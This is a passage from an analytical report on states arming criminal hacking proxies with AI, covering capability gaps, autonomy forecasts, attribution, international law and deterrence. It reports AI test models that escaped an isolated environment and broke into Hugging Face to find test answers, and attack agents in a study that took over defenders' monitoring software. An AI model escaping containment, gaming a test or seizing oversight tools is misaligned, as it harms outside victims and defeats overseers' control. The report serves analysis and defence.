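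AI companies are well placed to find the first three because they can compare accounts by payment details, working hours and the instructions users give to their agents. Anthropic learned the nickname of one of GTG-20006's operators and the career plans of one of the students. If a ShinyHunters affiliate had logged in with GTG-20006's keys or pasted in its private instructions, Anthropic might well have noticed.

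AI companies would be much less likely to notice a transfer that avoided their services. If a state ran a model it had stolen or built on its own servers and gave a gang access, the state and the gang would hold the evidence. The public would probably learn of it only through a leak, a defector or a police raid. Anthropic's statement that its cases are unconnected is therefore good evidence about how hackers got access to Claude, but weak evidence about how they might get access to a secret model.

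### How much time could a proxy relationship save?

Even a proven transfer might matter little if the criminals were about to get the same capability anyway. Suppose that a new hacking ability appears in a closed model in month 0. Criminals get it at the earliest of four dates: when an open-weight model matches it (*O*), when the closed model leaks (*L*), when someone sells access to it (*S*), and when a state transfers it to them (*T*). The time that the state saves them is

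min(*O*, *L*, *S*) − *T*,

or nothing if *T* is not the earliest date.

The date when open-weight models catch up is the easiest to estimate. In July 2026, British and American government testers gave the open-weight model Kimi K3 a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, K3 completed 17 steps on average, while the leading American models averaged 28.5. K3 finished the attack once in ten attempts, and the strongest closed models finished it six or seven times in ten.

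At the end of March, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that the best public models could complete a little more than half of a simulated attack on a company. If the two simulations were about equally hard, K3 in late July performed about as well as the best closed models had between January and March, a gap of four to six months. This rough estimate is measured from public release, so a state that stole a model before then would have a longer lead.

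The gap was wider in a test of writing exploits. The testers gave K3 a set of 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs websites' code. K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of its choice, while the most capable closed models did so on an average of 20 flaws (49%). With no successes in 41 tries, K3's true success rate could still be as high as about 7%, but that is far below the closed models' rate. We can't measure this gap in months until an open-weight model closes it.

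The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability. A criminal with a stolen key would usually face those safeguards, but a state with its own copy could remove them. K3's protections did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

The example below uses six months for the ordinary gap and invented numbers for everything else.

| Situation | Open model catches up | Leak | Access on sale | State transfer | Time saved |
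|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals can soon buy stolen logins | Month 6 | Month 12 | Month 1 | Month 2 | None |
| The developer restricts access and nobody sells any | Month 6 | Month 12 | Never | Month 2 | 4 months |
| As above, but open models need 15 months to catch up | Month 15 | Month 12 | Never | Month 2 | 10 months |
| The state uses the model alone before sharing it | Month 6 | Month 12 | Never | Month 8 | None |

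The first situation resembles the market for the Claude models in Anthropic's report. A state that gave a gang an ordinary account would save the gang a few weeks at most. A cautious state would probably produce the last situation, because it would share weights late and might choose an older model. In both situations, a transfer could have almost no effect.

The middle two are more worrying, and they apply to the best models. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal group, broke into an AI vendor's test system and then attacked about 30 AI companies in about four days. It tried more than a dozen ways to get a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but all failed. A state might be the quickest supplier for criminals who can't steal or buy such a model.

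A criminal gang could do a lot of damage in four months. Suppose the invented gang Tin Lantern attacks 20 companies a month, each as poorly defended as the simulated one. Its 80 attacks over that time would lead to about 8 complete break-ins at K3's success rate, or 48 to 56 at the closed models' rate. These rates come from only ten attempts each, so the real difference could be much smaller or larger.

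Some of the harm would also outlast the head start. Tin Lantern could use the stronger model to stockpile zero-days, or to plant hidden access in hundreds of networks, and return to them a year later. Defenders also most need exclusive access to a new model in the first months after it appears, to find and repair flaws before attackers find them. A state that shared the model during those months would therefore do more harm than you would expect from the length of the head start alone.

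A gang with a better model still faces other limits. The criminals in Anthropic's cases chose the targets, reviewed the results and turned stolen data into money themselves. A crew that can negotiate only five ransoms a month gains little from 50 break-ins. Most attackers don't need new exploits either. Hultquist told Matthews that they are mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues", only faster and on a larger scale, and open-weight models can already help with those.

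Most criminals probably gain little from AI that states share with their proxies, because they can use stolen accounts and free models before then or soon afterwards. Such sharing could be serious if a state had a secret model that was much better at finding and exploiting new security flaws, shared it within weeks, and chose a gang with enough skilled people to use it.

### Forecasts of fully autonomous hacking

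Skilled hackers might eventually become unnecessary. Some researchers expect "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents", AI systems that could run a hacking campaign against a well-defended network for weeks or months without continuous human supervision. A gang with such an agent would need far less expertise of its own, so a state could usefully give one to almost anyone.

Forecasts of when such agents will arrive often start from a model's time horizon. This is the length of the tasks that the model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, the wait is

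doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current horizon).

One possible target is a horizon of 192 hours, or 24 eight-hour working days. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that an OpenAI model released in December 2025 had a horizon of 6 hours 34 minutes on software tasks, and that horizons double about every seven months. At that rate, reaching 192 hours would take 7 × log₂(192 ÷ 6.57), or about 34 months. The UK's AI Security Institute tested hacking tasks in about mid-2025 and found a shorter horizon and slower doubling.

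| Starting point | Doubling time | Date of a 192-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Software tasks, 6 hours 34 minutes in December 2025 | 7 months | October 2028 |
| Same model, but succeeding 80% of the time: 55 minutes | 7 months | Mid-2030 |
| Hacking tasks, 1 hour 20 minutes in mid-2025 | 8 months | Spring 2030 |
| The 20-hour simulated network, July 2026 | 8 months | September 2028 |

The last row is a cruder calculation because it treats success on one simulation as a time horizon, but it is still a reason to think the slower forecast for hacking is too slow. That forecast put the horizon at about four hours in July 2026, yet the strongest closed models completed a 20-hour attack more than half the time.

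There are also good reasons to think that real autonomy will take longer than these dates suggest. The simulated network was weakly defended, and a system that succeeds half the time and alerts the victim the other half is not much use for espionage. Requiring 80% success on software tasks delays the date by almost two years. Horizons have also been 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen than on software tasks, and a long campaign can fail at its weakest step.

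The target is somewhat arbitrary. A month of expert work in a test, with a clear goal and a way to check success, differs from a month inside a bank whose staff are looking for intruders. In the real cases so far, agents have invented results, written exploits that failed, and left obvious traces. The steady doubling could also slow, or it could speed up if AI does more of the research that improves it.

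If open-weight models stay six months behind closed ones, criminals using open-weight models would have a 192-hour agent six months after the first closed one, whether that came in 2028 or 2030. A state could therefore give them a head start of at most six months. If the horizon doubles every eight months, open-weight models would be at about 114 hours when closed models reach 192, which is still long enough for a great deal of crime.

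## How do proxies and AI change attribution?

Proxies make it hard to connect a hacker to a government, and AI makes it harder to tell from an attack what kind of hacker carried it out. AI also creates new evidence, because a company that hosts a model can keep records of what each account asked the model to do. But when attackers run a model themselves, only they have those records.

### Three separate questions

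Attribution means finding out which machines and tools carried out an attack, which people used them, and whether a state is responsible. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026), which proposes a framework for cyber operations by AI systems, divides the problem similarly into whose system acted, who deployed it, and who gave the command.

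Suppose that Tin Lantern, the invented ransomware gang, breaks into a foreign shipping company.

| Question | Useful evidence | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Which machines and tools? | Network addresses, malware, stolen passwords, times of activity | The gang works through hacked or rented machines, with tools that others also have |
| Which people? | Nicknames, payments, leaked chats, arrests | Several people share an account, or a broker sells the access to someone else |
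| Is a state responsible? | Orders, payments from officials, intercepted calls, defectors | The gang may have acted for itself, for the state or for both |

A proxy mainly makes the last question harder to answer. Investigators could name every member of Tin Lantern and still not know whether an official had asked for the attack. Analysts have had the Conti gang's internal messages since 2022 and still disagree about whether the Russian state directed it.

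Tracing an attack to a government's own computers doesn't prove state responsibility. The Tallinn Manual, legal experts' study of how international law applies to cyber operations, calls this "usually insufficient evidence", as *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* notes. Criminals may have hacked the computers, or an employee may have used them for a private job.

### Why sophistication is weaker evidence

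For decades, investigators treated a sophisticated attack as a sign of a state and a crude one as a sign of amateurs or petty criminals, according to *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026). In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that "sophistication has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". Its report describes an activist, criminals and Russian spies who each ran campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

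Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much this matters. In terms of odds, it is

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if a state did it ÷ chance of the evidence if criminals did it).

Suppose investigators first think a state and ordinary criminals are equally likely to be behind an attack, giving odds of 1 to 1. They then find that the attack was highly skilled. Suppose also that 45% of state attacks and 5% of criminal attacks are this skilled (these numbers are invented). A state attack is nine times as likely as a criminal one to be this skilled, so the odds become 9 to 1, or a 90% chance that a state was behind it.

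If AI raises the criminals' figure from 5% to 30%, the same evidence is only 1.5 times as likely if a state did it as if criminals did, and the chance that a state did it falls to 60%. Skill becomes weaker evidence of a state's involvement because criminals are catching up, even though state hackers have not changed.

Attribution also depends on the initial estimate of how likely a state is to be responsible. Before looking at the evidence, a hospital might put that chance at only 10%, because most of its attackers are criminals.

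| Chance of a state beforehand | After evidence nine times likelier under a state | After evidence 1.5 times likelier under a state |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 60% |
| 10% | 50% | 14% |

Investigators can make up for weak clues by collecting more of them. If each clue is 1.5 times as likely when a state is behind the attack as when one isn't, it takes six independent clues to outweigh a single clue that is nine times as likely. But clues from an AI-run attack are often not independent. Clean code, great speed and a wide range of techniques may all result from the attacker using a good model, in which case they should count as roughly one clue.

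The skill shown in a proxy's attack may not help investigators tell whether a state ordered it, and this was already true before AI. If they know that Tin Lantern attacked the shipping company, they will see the same people and tools whether or not it acted on orders. If they started with a 50% estimate that it did, that evidence leaves the estimate at 50%.

AI might also help hackers pose as a particular state group. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) instructed agents running Claude Opus 4.6 to imitate five groups, including Russia's Cozy Bear and North Korea's Lazarus Group. The agents attacked simulated networks that other AI agents defended. The attackers broke into a company network in all ten attempts, and 55% to 80% of the techniques they used appeared in the published profile of the group they imitated. All ten attempts on a better-protected military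 network failed or ended in stalemate.

Balassone and colleagues conclude that AI fundamentally undermines attribution based on hackers' techniques, but their result supports this less strongly than it seems to. They wrote each agent's instructions from the same public profiles they later used to score it. Many techniques are also common to many groups, so a hacker imitating nobody might score fairly high. The score doesn't show whether an experienced analyst would be fooled, since analysts also look at servers, language, targets and secret intelligence. The lead researchers work for Alias Robotics, which supplies AI for cybersecurity, so they have a commercial interest in the subject.

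They also found that in eight of the ten successful attacks, the agents took over the defenders' own monitoring software and used it to control hacked machines, though none of the profiles called for this. Agents posing as different groups behaved alike, presumably because they were running on the same model. Analysts may therefore learn to recognise a model by its behaviour, though that would help them identify the tool, not the person using it.

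The choice of target is still useful evidence of who is behind an attack. Few criminals would spend days studying a drone's vision system, as the Russian spies whom Anthropic calls GTG-20006 did. But a gang working on a state's orders would choose the same targets as the state's own officers, and a hacker who wanted to frame a state could choose them too.

### What AI providers can see

An agent that uses a hosted model sends text to the provider at every step. The provider's logs can include the operator's instructions, stolen files, session times, and account and payment details. They may also include the agent's configuration, such as standing instructions it follows in every attack. Anthropic found that GTG-20006's human operator stepped in mainly to revise such instructions.

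Malware rarely reveals why someone wanted to attack a target, but a prompt to an AI model can. If a Tin Lantern member typed "the colonel needs the ministry's files by Friday", that would be better evidence of a state's role than malware analysis could provide. It would not be proof, since the member could be boasting or trying to mislead whoever read the logs.

The right log is hard to find. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, point out that the victim can't see the account behind the attack, while the provider can see it but can't easily tell which of its many sessions is the attack. They propose that the police or another authorised body put a distinctive phrase, such as a made-up reference code, where the attacking agent will read it. The provider would then search a short period of its logs for the phrase.

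An attacker could defeat exact-phrase markers by rewording everything before the model reads it. So Chocron and colleagues also tested markers based on meaning, such as an unusual combination of subject and style on a web page. An attacker who removes one of these also removes information that the agent needs for its task. In the tests, exact phrases identified the right session almost every time when the operator was not trying to hide, and the meaning-based markers still worked after rewording.

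Even a perfect match identifies only an account. The key that the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates stole would have led investigators to its owner rather than to them. Accounts can also mislead when a company passes on other people's requests. According to Otto, Anthropic says that the Chinese AI companies Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded their own customers' requests to Claude. One request, from a user probably affiliated with China's military, involved surveillance footage of a person who was being tracked. Anyone who looked only at the accounts would have linked that request to an AI company.

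Attribution that relies on an AI company's record of prompts doesn't work if attackers run the model themselves, because no outside company receives their prompts. The attackers may still keep logs, but they can delete them. A company that rents accelerators to the attackers may know who paid and when the machines were busy, but it normally has no reason to read their prompts.

The method that Chocron and colleagues propose assumes an honest provider, so it would not help if an intelligence service hosted a model for Tin Lantern. But a leak of the service's logs could reveal far more than the Conti chats did, because it would show who created the gang's account and what the gang did with it.

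### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face, the website for sharing AI models, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had a log of more than 17,000 events but did not know which model powered the agent. It thought the attacker might have used a jailbroken hosted model or an open-weight one, and it reported the break-in to law enforcement (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026).

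Neither guess was right. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. It had been testing their hacking ability with some safeguards turned off, in a supposedly isolated environment. The models got out and searched Hugging Face for the answers to the test. Nobody at OpenAI had chosen Hugging Face as a target.

The network traces could easily have led to innocent people, because the agents used login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed and worked partly from a machine belonging to another company's customer. Comparing OpenAI's records with Hugging Face's solved the case, and OpenAI describes this comparison in its technical report. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI to investigate strange activity on its own network.

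On 20 July OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored on an outside account. When they asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, they learned that it had already replaced two because of the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. The server's name alone would have been weak evidence, since OpenAI could have been another victim. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI realised from this conversation that its agents were responsible.

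The case therefore depended on the agents' owner checking its records and coming forward, and even a willing owner can be slow to do so. On 27 June, before the break-in, an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were probing the company's internal network, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI did not notice the later hacking spree until after someone had notified the FBI. If the agents had belonged to a gang or an intelligence service, their owner would not have contacted Hugging Face to share what it knew.

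Hugging Face disclosed the break-in five days before the public learned who was behind it. A victim may have to decide during such a gap whether to notify clients, insurers and regulators. Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap* points out that these decisions can depend on whether the attacker was a criminal, a state or, as here, a laboratory running a test.

No government appears to have publicly blamed another state during those five days, but the mistake would have been easy to make. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws, hid behind other people's accounts and downloaded four private collections of Hugging Face's code, which by traditional reasoning looked like espionage. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, who spent decades in national security, said in *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance* (Hendrix, 2026) that he would have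 expected a criminal group to be behind the first such incident.

After the announcement, Hugging Face's chief executive, Delangue (2026), wrote on X that his company had suspected a leading AI laboratory because the agent was so sophisticated. The company had not mentioned this suspicion in its disclosure, and people often remember their guesses as better than they were, but the reasoning is sound. Sophistication may now be better evidence of which model an attacker has than of the attacker's skill, and this narrows the list of suspects as long as only a few organisations have the best models. The clue will lose its value once anyone can download a model of the same quality.

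The agents' choice of data supported OpenAI's explanation. According to Hugging Face's later account, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed connected with hacking tests. A spy or an extortionist would probably have taken more.

Schneier thinks that if the model had come from a Chinese company, the result would have been "an international crisis". Foreign governments would have wanted to see the company's internal logs before they believed that the attack was an accident, and the company might have refused to share them. Governments could also mistake a deliberate attack for an accident. Now that a real test has escaped and attacked another company, a state could claim that its proxy's deliberate attack was an accident too.

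### When is a state legally responsible?

Governments can publicly blame another state without proving a breach of international law, and they usually do. Hakmeh and colleagues found that no state had explicitly connected such an accusation to a violation of international law. Legal responsibility still matters because it allows the victim state to take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts such as freezing the other state's assets. If the victim blames the wrong state, its response may be unlawful.

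The main rules are in the Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. Many of them reflect customary law, which binds states without a treaty. The victim has to show that the conduct is attributable to the state and that it violated one of the state's international obligations.

Suppose an intelligence service gives Tin Lantern a login to a powerful model on the service's own servers and lets the gang choose its targets. The gang then shuts down a hospital in another country. Tin Lantern is not part of the government and no law gives it official powers, so the victim would probably have to rely on Article 8, which makes a state responsible for people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control.

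The International Court of Justice interprets control strictly. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), it held that the United States had financed, trained and armed the contra rebels but was not responsible for their abuses, because it did not have "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses happened. According to Hakmeh and colleagues, paying a group, suggesting targets or tolerating its attacks is not enough by itself. Providing a login is a form of support, so under this test the attack on the hospital would almost certainly not be attributable to the state unless an officer had told the gang to carry it out.

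The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser test, "overall control", for organised groups in armed conflict. A state can meet it by helping to organise or plan a group's operations, even if it doesn't order each one, but not just by financing or equipping the group. The login alone would therefore fail this test too. The result could change if, during a war, the service also planned Tin Lantern's campaigns and left the gang to choose only the individual victims.

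Hosting the model complicates attribution, because the service could read every prompt and close the account at any time. Being able to stop an attack probably does not amount to controlling it. But if an officer had to approve each attack before the model started, the state would be much closer to effective control. The service could also help choose the gang's targets without discussing them with the gang, for example by using the model's standing instructions to tell it to look for weaknesses in hospitals first. No international court has ruled on a case like this, or on any dispute between states about a cyber operation.

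Some scholars want a lower threshold for attribution, such as "soft control". They argue that the current rules date from a time when proxies fought with guns and tanks, which came mostly from states, whereas hackers can easily buy what they need. A secret AI model would be more like the tanks, because a gang could get it only from the state. Yet even heavy dependence on a state's equipment does not meet the effective control test.

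*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* proposes applying a standard from the law on military commanders to AI. A commander who authorised an AI system would be responsible if they knew or should have known what kinds of acts it would carry out, and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent unlawful use. An officer who gave a ransomware gang an AI hacking system would find it hard to claim ignorance, but the proposal would cover them only if they counted as the commander of a system that the gang was using.

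The victim could also argue that giving the gang access was itself unlawful. In the Nicaragua case, the court found that the United States had broken international law by arming and training the contras, although it was not responsible for everything they did. On this argument, the victim would need to prove that the state supplied the AI for use against the victim, but not that the state controlled the attack. Proving why the AI was supplied would still be difficult if the only evidence was on the intelligence service's servers.

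Article 11 applies when a state later acknowledges conduct and adopts it as its own. Praise or general support is not enough. In 2017 Vladimir Putin spoke of the "theoretical possibility" that patriotic Russian hackers had interfered in American elections. Hakmeh and colleagues think this would be unlikely to qualify. Tin Lantern's government would not adopt the hospital attack by calling it regrettable but understandable, but it might by declaring that the gang had acted for the nation and should continue. A state that uses a gang for deniability is unlikely to make such a declaration.

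The last possibility is *due diligence*, a state's duty not to knowingly let others use its territory to harm other states. It doesn't require proof that the state controlled the gang. A UN expert group agreed in 2015 that states should follow this principle in cyberspace as a voluntary norm. Most states that have published a position consider it legally binding, and France and Switzerland say that a breach can justify countermeasures. The United States, Britain, Canada, Israel and New Zealand do not accept that it is customary law.

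If the duty is binding, it fits the Tin Lantern case better than the other rules do. States disagree about whether a government must know of the harmful activity or only should have known. A service that reads the gang's prompts does know, and it could stop the attack by closing the account. Its logs would be evidence of both its knowledge and its ability to stop the attack, if the victim could get them. The model also runs on the state's territory, so the duty might apply even if every member of the gang lived abroad. If the service had given the model's weights to a gang in another country, the attack would no longer pass through the state's territory, and the duty to stop it would fall mainly on the country where the gang was working.

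## Can states be deterred from using or arming criminal proxies?

Sanctions, arrests and takedowns have frightened some criminal hackers and ruined a few of their businesses. There is no public evidence that these measures have made Russia, the best-studied case, rely less on proxies. A threat to punish states that give AI to gangs might work better, but only if victims can tell whether a state supplied the AI.

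### Punishment and denial

Deterrence by punishment means threatening attackers with penalties after an attack, such as sanctions or prison. Deterrence by denial means making an attack less likely to succeed, so that attackers decide it isn't worth the effort.

Punishment fails if the victim can't identify the attacker or is afraid to retaliate. Denial is less demanding, because an updated server keeps attackers out whoever they are. But the defender still has to know what the attackers want and how they might get it, and the attackers have to believe that the defences will hold. Both kinds of deterrence also depend on the state's control over its proxy. If a government decides that attacks on foreign hospitals are no longer worthwhile, the hospitals are safer only if the gang obeys an order to stop.

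Good defences can limit the damage from attacks without deterring anyone. Hakmeh and colleagues credit Ukraine's improved networks and Western help with preventing Russian hackers from achieving the strategic effects Moscow seems to have expected. But the attacks have continued through four years of war.

A punishment also has to depend on what the state does. Suppose that using a gang is worth *B* to a state and that punishment would cost it *C*. The threat works if

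(*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *C* > *B*,

where *p*₁ is the chance of punishment if the state uses the gang and *p*₀ is the chance if it does not. A state that expects punishment either way has no reason to hold back.

In an invented example, a state gains 6 from using a gang (*B*) and loses 20 if it is punished (*C*). If the chance of punishment is 50% when it uses the gang and 10% when it doesn't, using the gang adds an expected loss of 0.4 × 20 = 8. This is more than the state gains, so it holds back. If victims start blaming the government for almost any attack from its territory, the chances might rise to 80% and 60%. The state is then punished more often, but using the gang adds an expected loss of only 0.2 × 20 = 4, so it uses the gang.

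### What sanctions and takedowns achieved

The American sanctions of December 2019 made it illegal for Americans to pay Evil Corp, so the gang hid its identity. By about May 2020 it was using a new ransomware program, WastedLocker, and it later used others called Hades and Macaw. Its members later moved to LockBit, which also hid them, because a victim would see only one of LockBit's many affiliates. When police seized LockBit's records in 2024, the UK National Crime Agency identified one affiliate as Aleksandr Ryzhenkov, the deputy of Evil Corp's leader.

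The sanctions slowed Evil Corp down, made it give up a familiar brand and probably deprived it of some ransoms. But punishing a proxy can make it more dependent on the state that protects it. The sanctions may have pushed Evil Corp closer to the Russian state, since its leader's father-in-law, a former FSB official, arranged security for senior members during this period.

In January 2022 the FSB arrested 14 suspected members of REvil, another ransomware gang, and said it was acting at the request of the United States. REvil had gone offline in October 2021. Russia invaded Ukraine about six weeks after the arrests, and cooperation with Washington broke down. Russian courts convicted eight of the men, mainly of payment-card crimes. Four received sentences of between four and a half and six years in October 2024. The other four received five years in June 2025 but were released for time served.

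The REvil sentences were milder than American ones, as Recorded Future says, but it wrongly calls these eight men's sentences suspended. Yaroslav Vasinskyi, a Ukrainian who worked with REvil, was sentenced in the United States to 13 years and seven months.

Operation Cronos, which the National Crime Agency led in February 2024, did more lasting damage to its target, LockBit. Police from more than ten countries seized the gang's servers, froze cryptocurrency and exposed internal data. LockBit had a new website within about five days, but the agency reported in May that the gang's monthly attacks in the UK had fallen by 73%. Hakmeh and colleagues find that it has shown little real recovery since. Affiliates could no longer trust LockBit to keep their identities secret.

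Operation Endgame, a series of international police actions that began in May 2024, targeted the suppliers of ransomware gangs. These included money launderers and the makers of loaders, programs that install other malware on a hacked computer. The police also published videos meant to unsettle individual criminals and persuade them to inform on others. One target in 2025 was Lumma, a rented program that steals passwords. Lumma's sellers lost their infrastructure that May but kept selling through private channels, and on 29 August they were again advertising updates on a criminal forum.

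| Action | Effect | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions on Evil Corp, December 2019 | The gang dropped its Dridex malware and had to hide its identity | New ransomware in about five months |
| REvil arrests, January 2022 | 14 arrests and eight convictions | The gang was already offline and made no lasting return |
| Operation Cronos, February 2024 | Monthly LockBit attacks in the UK down 73% by May | New website in about five days; reputation never restored |
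| Operation Endgame against Lumma, May 2025 | Infrastructure lost | Public sales again in about three months |

An affiliate who leaves LockBit for another gang still carries out ransomware attacks, so the effect on ransomware as a whole matters more than the effect on LockBit. Recorded Future counted 192 new ransomware variants from May to December 2024 and 236 from January to September 2025, a rise from 24 to about 26 a month. The number of new websites for extorting victims rose faster, from about four a month to nearly seven.

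These figures count new gang names, not attacks, and some of the names were weak evidence of new activity. The website of one supposed gang, Babuk 2.0, mostly showed victims that other gangs had already listed. Takedowns may even have increased the count by breaking up large gangs. Hakmeh and colleagues cite some evidence that ransomware fell significantly after enforcement, but judge that these tactical gains have not done lasting damage to the whole system. Hosting companies, cryptocurrency exchanges and technical suppliers have mostly survived, and hackers who lose one gang can use them to build another.

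### Whom Russia arrests

In September 2024, American and European authorities seized infrastructure and money from Cryptex and two other services run by Sergei Ivanov, which the United States accuses of laundering more than a billion dollars. About a week later, Russia's Investigative Committee announced its own case, claiming to have detained nearly 100 people and seized roubles worth $16 million. Recorded Future thinks such a complicated investigation would have taken longer, and that Russian authorities had probably been watching Ivanov for some time before foreign pressure made an arrest worthwhile.

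The leaders of Conti and Trickbot fared much better. In 2025, European police put four suspected Trickbot members on the EU's most-wanted list, including Vitalii Kovalev, who German authorities say is the gang's boss, known as Stern. By September, Recorded Future had seen no Russian action against any of them. Russian authorities had detained a few lesser members but released at least one.

Recorded Future's explanation is that Ivanov's services only moved money, while Conti's leaders also gave information to the intelligence services. This fits the leaked chats, but there are few cases to test it on. The Investigative Committee may instead have had no reason to protect people who were useful to the FSB, or Conti may have paid better bribes. Recorded Future acknowledges both bribery and rivalry between agencies.

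The theory can also explain almost any outcome, because a group can be called expendable if its members are arrested and useful if they are released. The hosting company Aeza is harder to explain. Recorded Future links it to infrastructure for a pro-Kremlin disinformation campaign, which should have made it useful, yet Russian police arrested two of its executives in April 2025 for allegedly hosting an online drug market. The authorities may have considered selling drugs to Russians worse than hacking foreigners, but in that case usefulness to the state is not the only thing that matters.

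Prisoner exchanges weaken deterrence further, at least for well-connected hackers, who have less to fear from a long foreign sentence if they expect their government to trade for them. In August 2024 the United States released Vladislav Klyushin, whose company had contracts with the Kremlin, and Roman Seleznev, the son of a member of the Russian parliament. Klyushin's scheme had made $93 million by trading on stolen corporate information. Alexander Vinnik, who had admitted laundering billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, returned to Russia in February 2025.

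Criminals respond to threats from their own government. After the arrest of someone linked to REvil in November 2023, members of another gang, Black Basta, wiped the cryptocurrency wallets and data they had shared with him. Ransomware operators have long told affiliates not to attack former Soviet countries, and Recorded Future found that they now also forbid attacks on the BRICS countries, such as China, India and Brazil. Russia therefore has considerable influence over whom its gangs attack, even if it directs few of them. This makes pressure on Moscow more reasonable, but it also suggests Moscow will respond by giving up the criminals it values least. A gang the state had trusted with a powerful AI system would probably be among the last it gave up.

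Maurer predicted in about 2018 that serious consequences would lead states to tighten their control over proxies, and that minor consequences would only make hackers stealthier. The second prediction has held up better so far. Some gangs now demand deposits of about $5,000 from new affiliates and do more of their recruiting in private. Hakmeh and colleagues find no public evidence that the pressure has changed Russia's strategy.

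### Does deniability protect a state?

Researchers disagree about whether using proxies protects a state from retaliation. Alexander Leslie, in *The Journal of Intelligence, Conflict, and Warfare*, argues that states make cyber operations ambiguous so that they can pass the risk to someone else and keep the benefits. He compares Russia, China, Iran and North Korea and finds that their ties to criminals differ, but that all four want uncertain attribution and limited retaliation. This is evidence of what states hope to gain from proxies, but it doesn't show whether they succeed.

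The historians Rory Cormac and Richard Aldrich doubt that deniability was ever very plausible. In *Grey is the new black* (2018), they define covert action as "unacknowledged interference in the affairs of others", which doesn't require secrecy. They argue that leaders now embrace implausible deniability because the ambiguity is useful even when few people believe the denial. A state may want its victim to suspect it, since an attack that nobody connects with the state can't intimidate anyone on its behalf. In later work on outsourced cyber power, Canfil also challenges the idea that proxies reliably shield states, and argues that using them may no longer be worthwhile.

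Survey experiments offer some evidence, though they measure what people say about hypothetical attacks. Williamson (2024), in *Do Proxies Provide Plausible Deniability?*, asked Americans about attacks by Chinese, Russian and Iranian actors. People blamed the sponsoring state less when it used a proxy, but they did not want forceful retaliation any less.

In *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (2026), Sukin and Hedgecock gave 735 American military cadets a scenario in which attackers cross into Somalia and kill or injure four American soldiers and eight civilians. The attackers were Iran's army, insurgents sponsored by Iran, or insurgents with no named sponsor, and they used either weapons or a cyberattack. The cadets chose a response, such as a military strike, a cyber operation, sanctions or no action. They were more likely to escalate when attacks were more deniable,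 but they chose less intense responses.

The finding about escalation is weaker than it sounds because it depends on how Sukin and Hedgecock define the term. They count it as escalation to respond to a cyberattack with weapons, or to a proxy's attack by attacking its sponsor. An open armed attack by Iran's army is already at the top of both scales, so cadets responding to one have little room to escalate. The finding that deniable attacks drew milder responses avoids this problem and supports the view that deniability gives states some protection. But the scenario was an attack with casualties among soldiers, and cadets tend to be more hawkish than civilians, so neither finding is strong evidence of how a government would respond to a ransomware attack.

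The results most relevant to AI may be those from the cadets who read about insurgents with no named sponsor. About 58% of them still guessed that a state was behind the attack, as critics of deniability would expect, but they disagreed about which one. Of these 141 cadets, 44 blamed Iran, 29 China, 20 Russia and 9 Somalia. In the formula above, such guessing raises *p*₀, the risk of punishment for states that did nothing.

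A state that denies involvement may be addressing other countries more than the victim. Sukin and Hedgecock point out that a denial gives sympathetic audiences a reason to say there is no proof. This can matter a great deal when many governments must agree on a punishment. The EU's cyber sanctions require unanimity, so even an implausible denial can help if it makes one of the 27 members hesitate.

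### A declared policy on stolen models

A state that has stolen a frontier model could pass it to a gang, so deterring the theft would remove one way for gangs to get such models. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the United States decide in advance how it would respond to the theft of model weights or sabotage of AI infrastructure. A detailed, mostly classified policy would guide officials, and a shorter public statement would warn other governments of consequences such as sanctions, without committing to a specific response to each act.

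The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked this strategy the most important of their proposals for AI security. It did not make their list of the ten most cost-effective, because several government departments would have to agree on it and no office is currently responsible for it. Some of the researchers work for companies that sell AI security services, but those companies would gain more from the paper's other recommendations, such as audits and security testing.

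The case for declaring a policy in advance is that a spy agency might otherwise reasonably conclude that stealing a frontier model would bring little more than an indictment. Private companies own most of these models, and Washington has not said what it would do if a foreign government stole one. A policy announced after a theft would come too late to prevent it, and no punishment could get the weights back.

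It would be a mistake, though, to use every available punishment on the theft itself. If a state loses the full 20 points to sanctions for stealing a model, and no further punishment is possible, it loses nothing more by giving a copy to Tin Lantern, the invented ransomware gang. Holding some punishment in reserve would give a government that had already stolen a model a reason to keep it from criminals. Gekker and colleagues recommend matching the response to the type of hostile act, which would allow this, but their categories of theft, sabotage and coercion don't include passing a model to a proxy.

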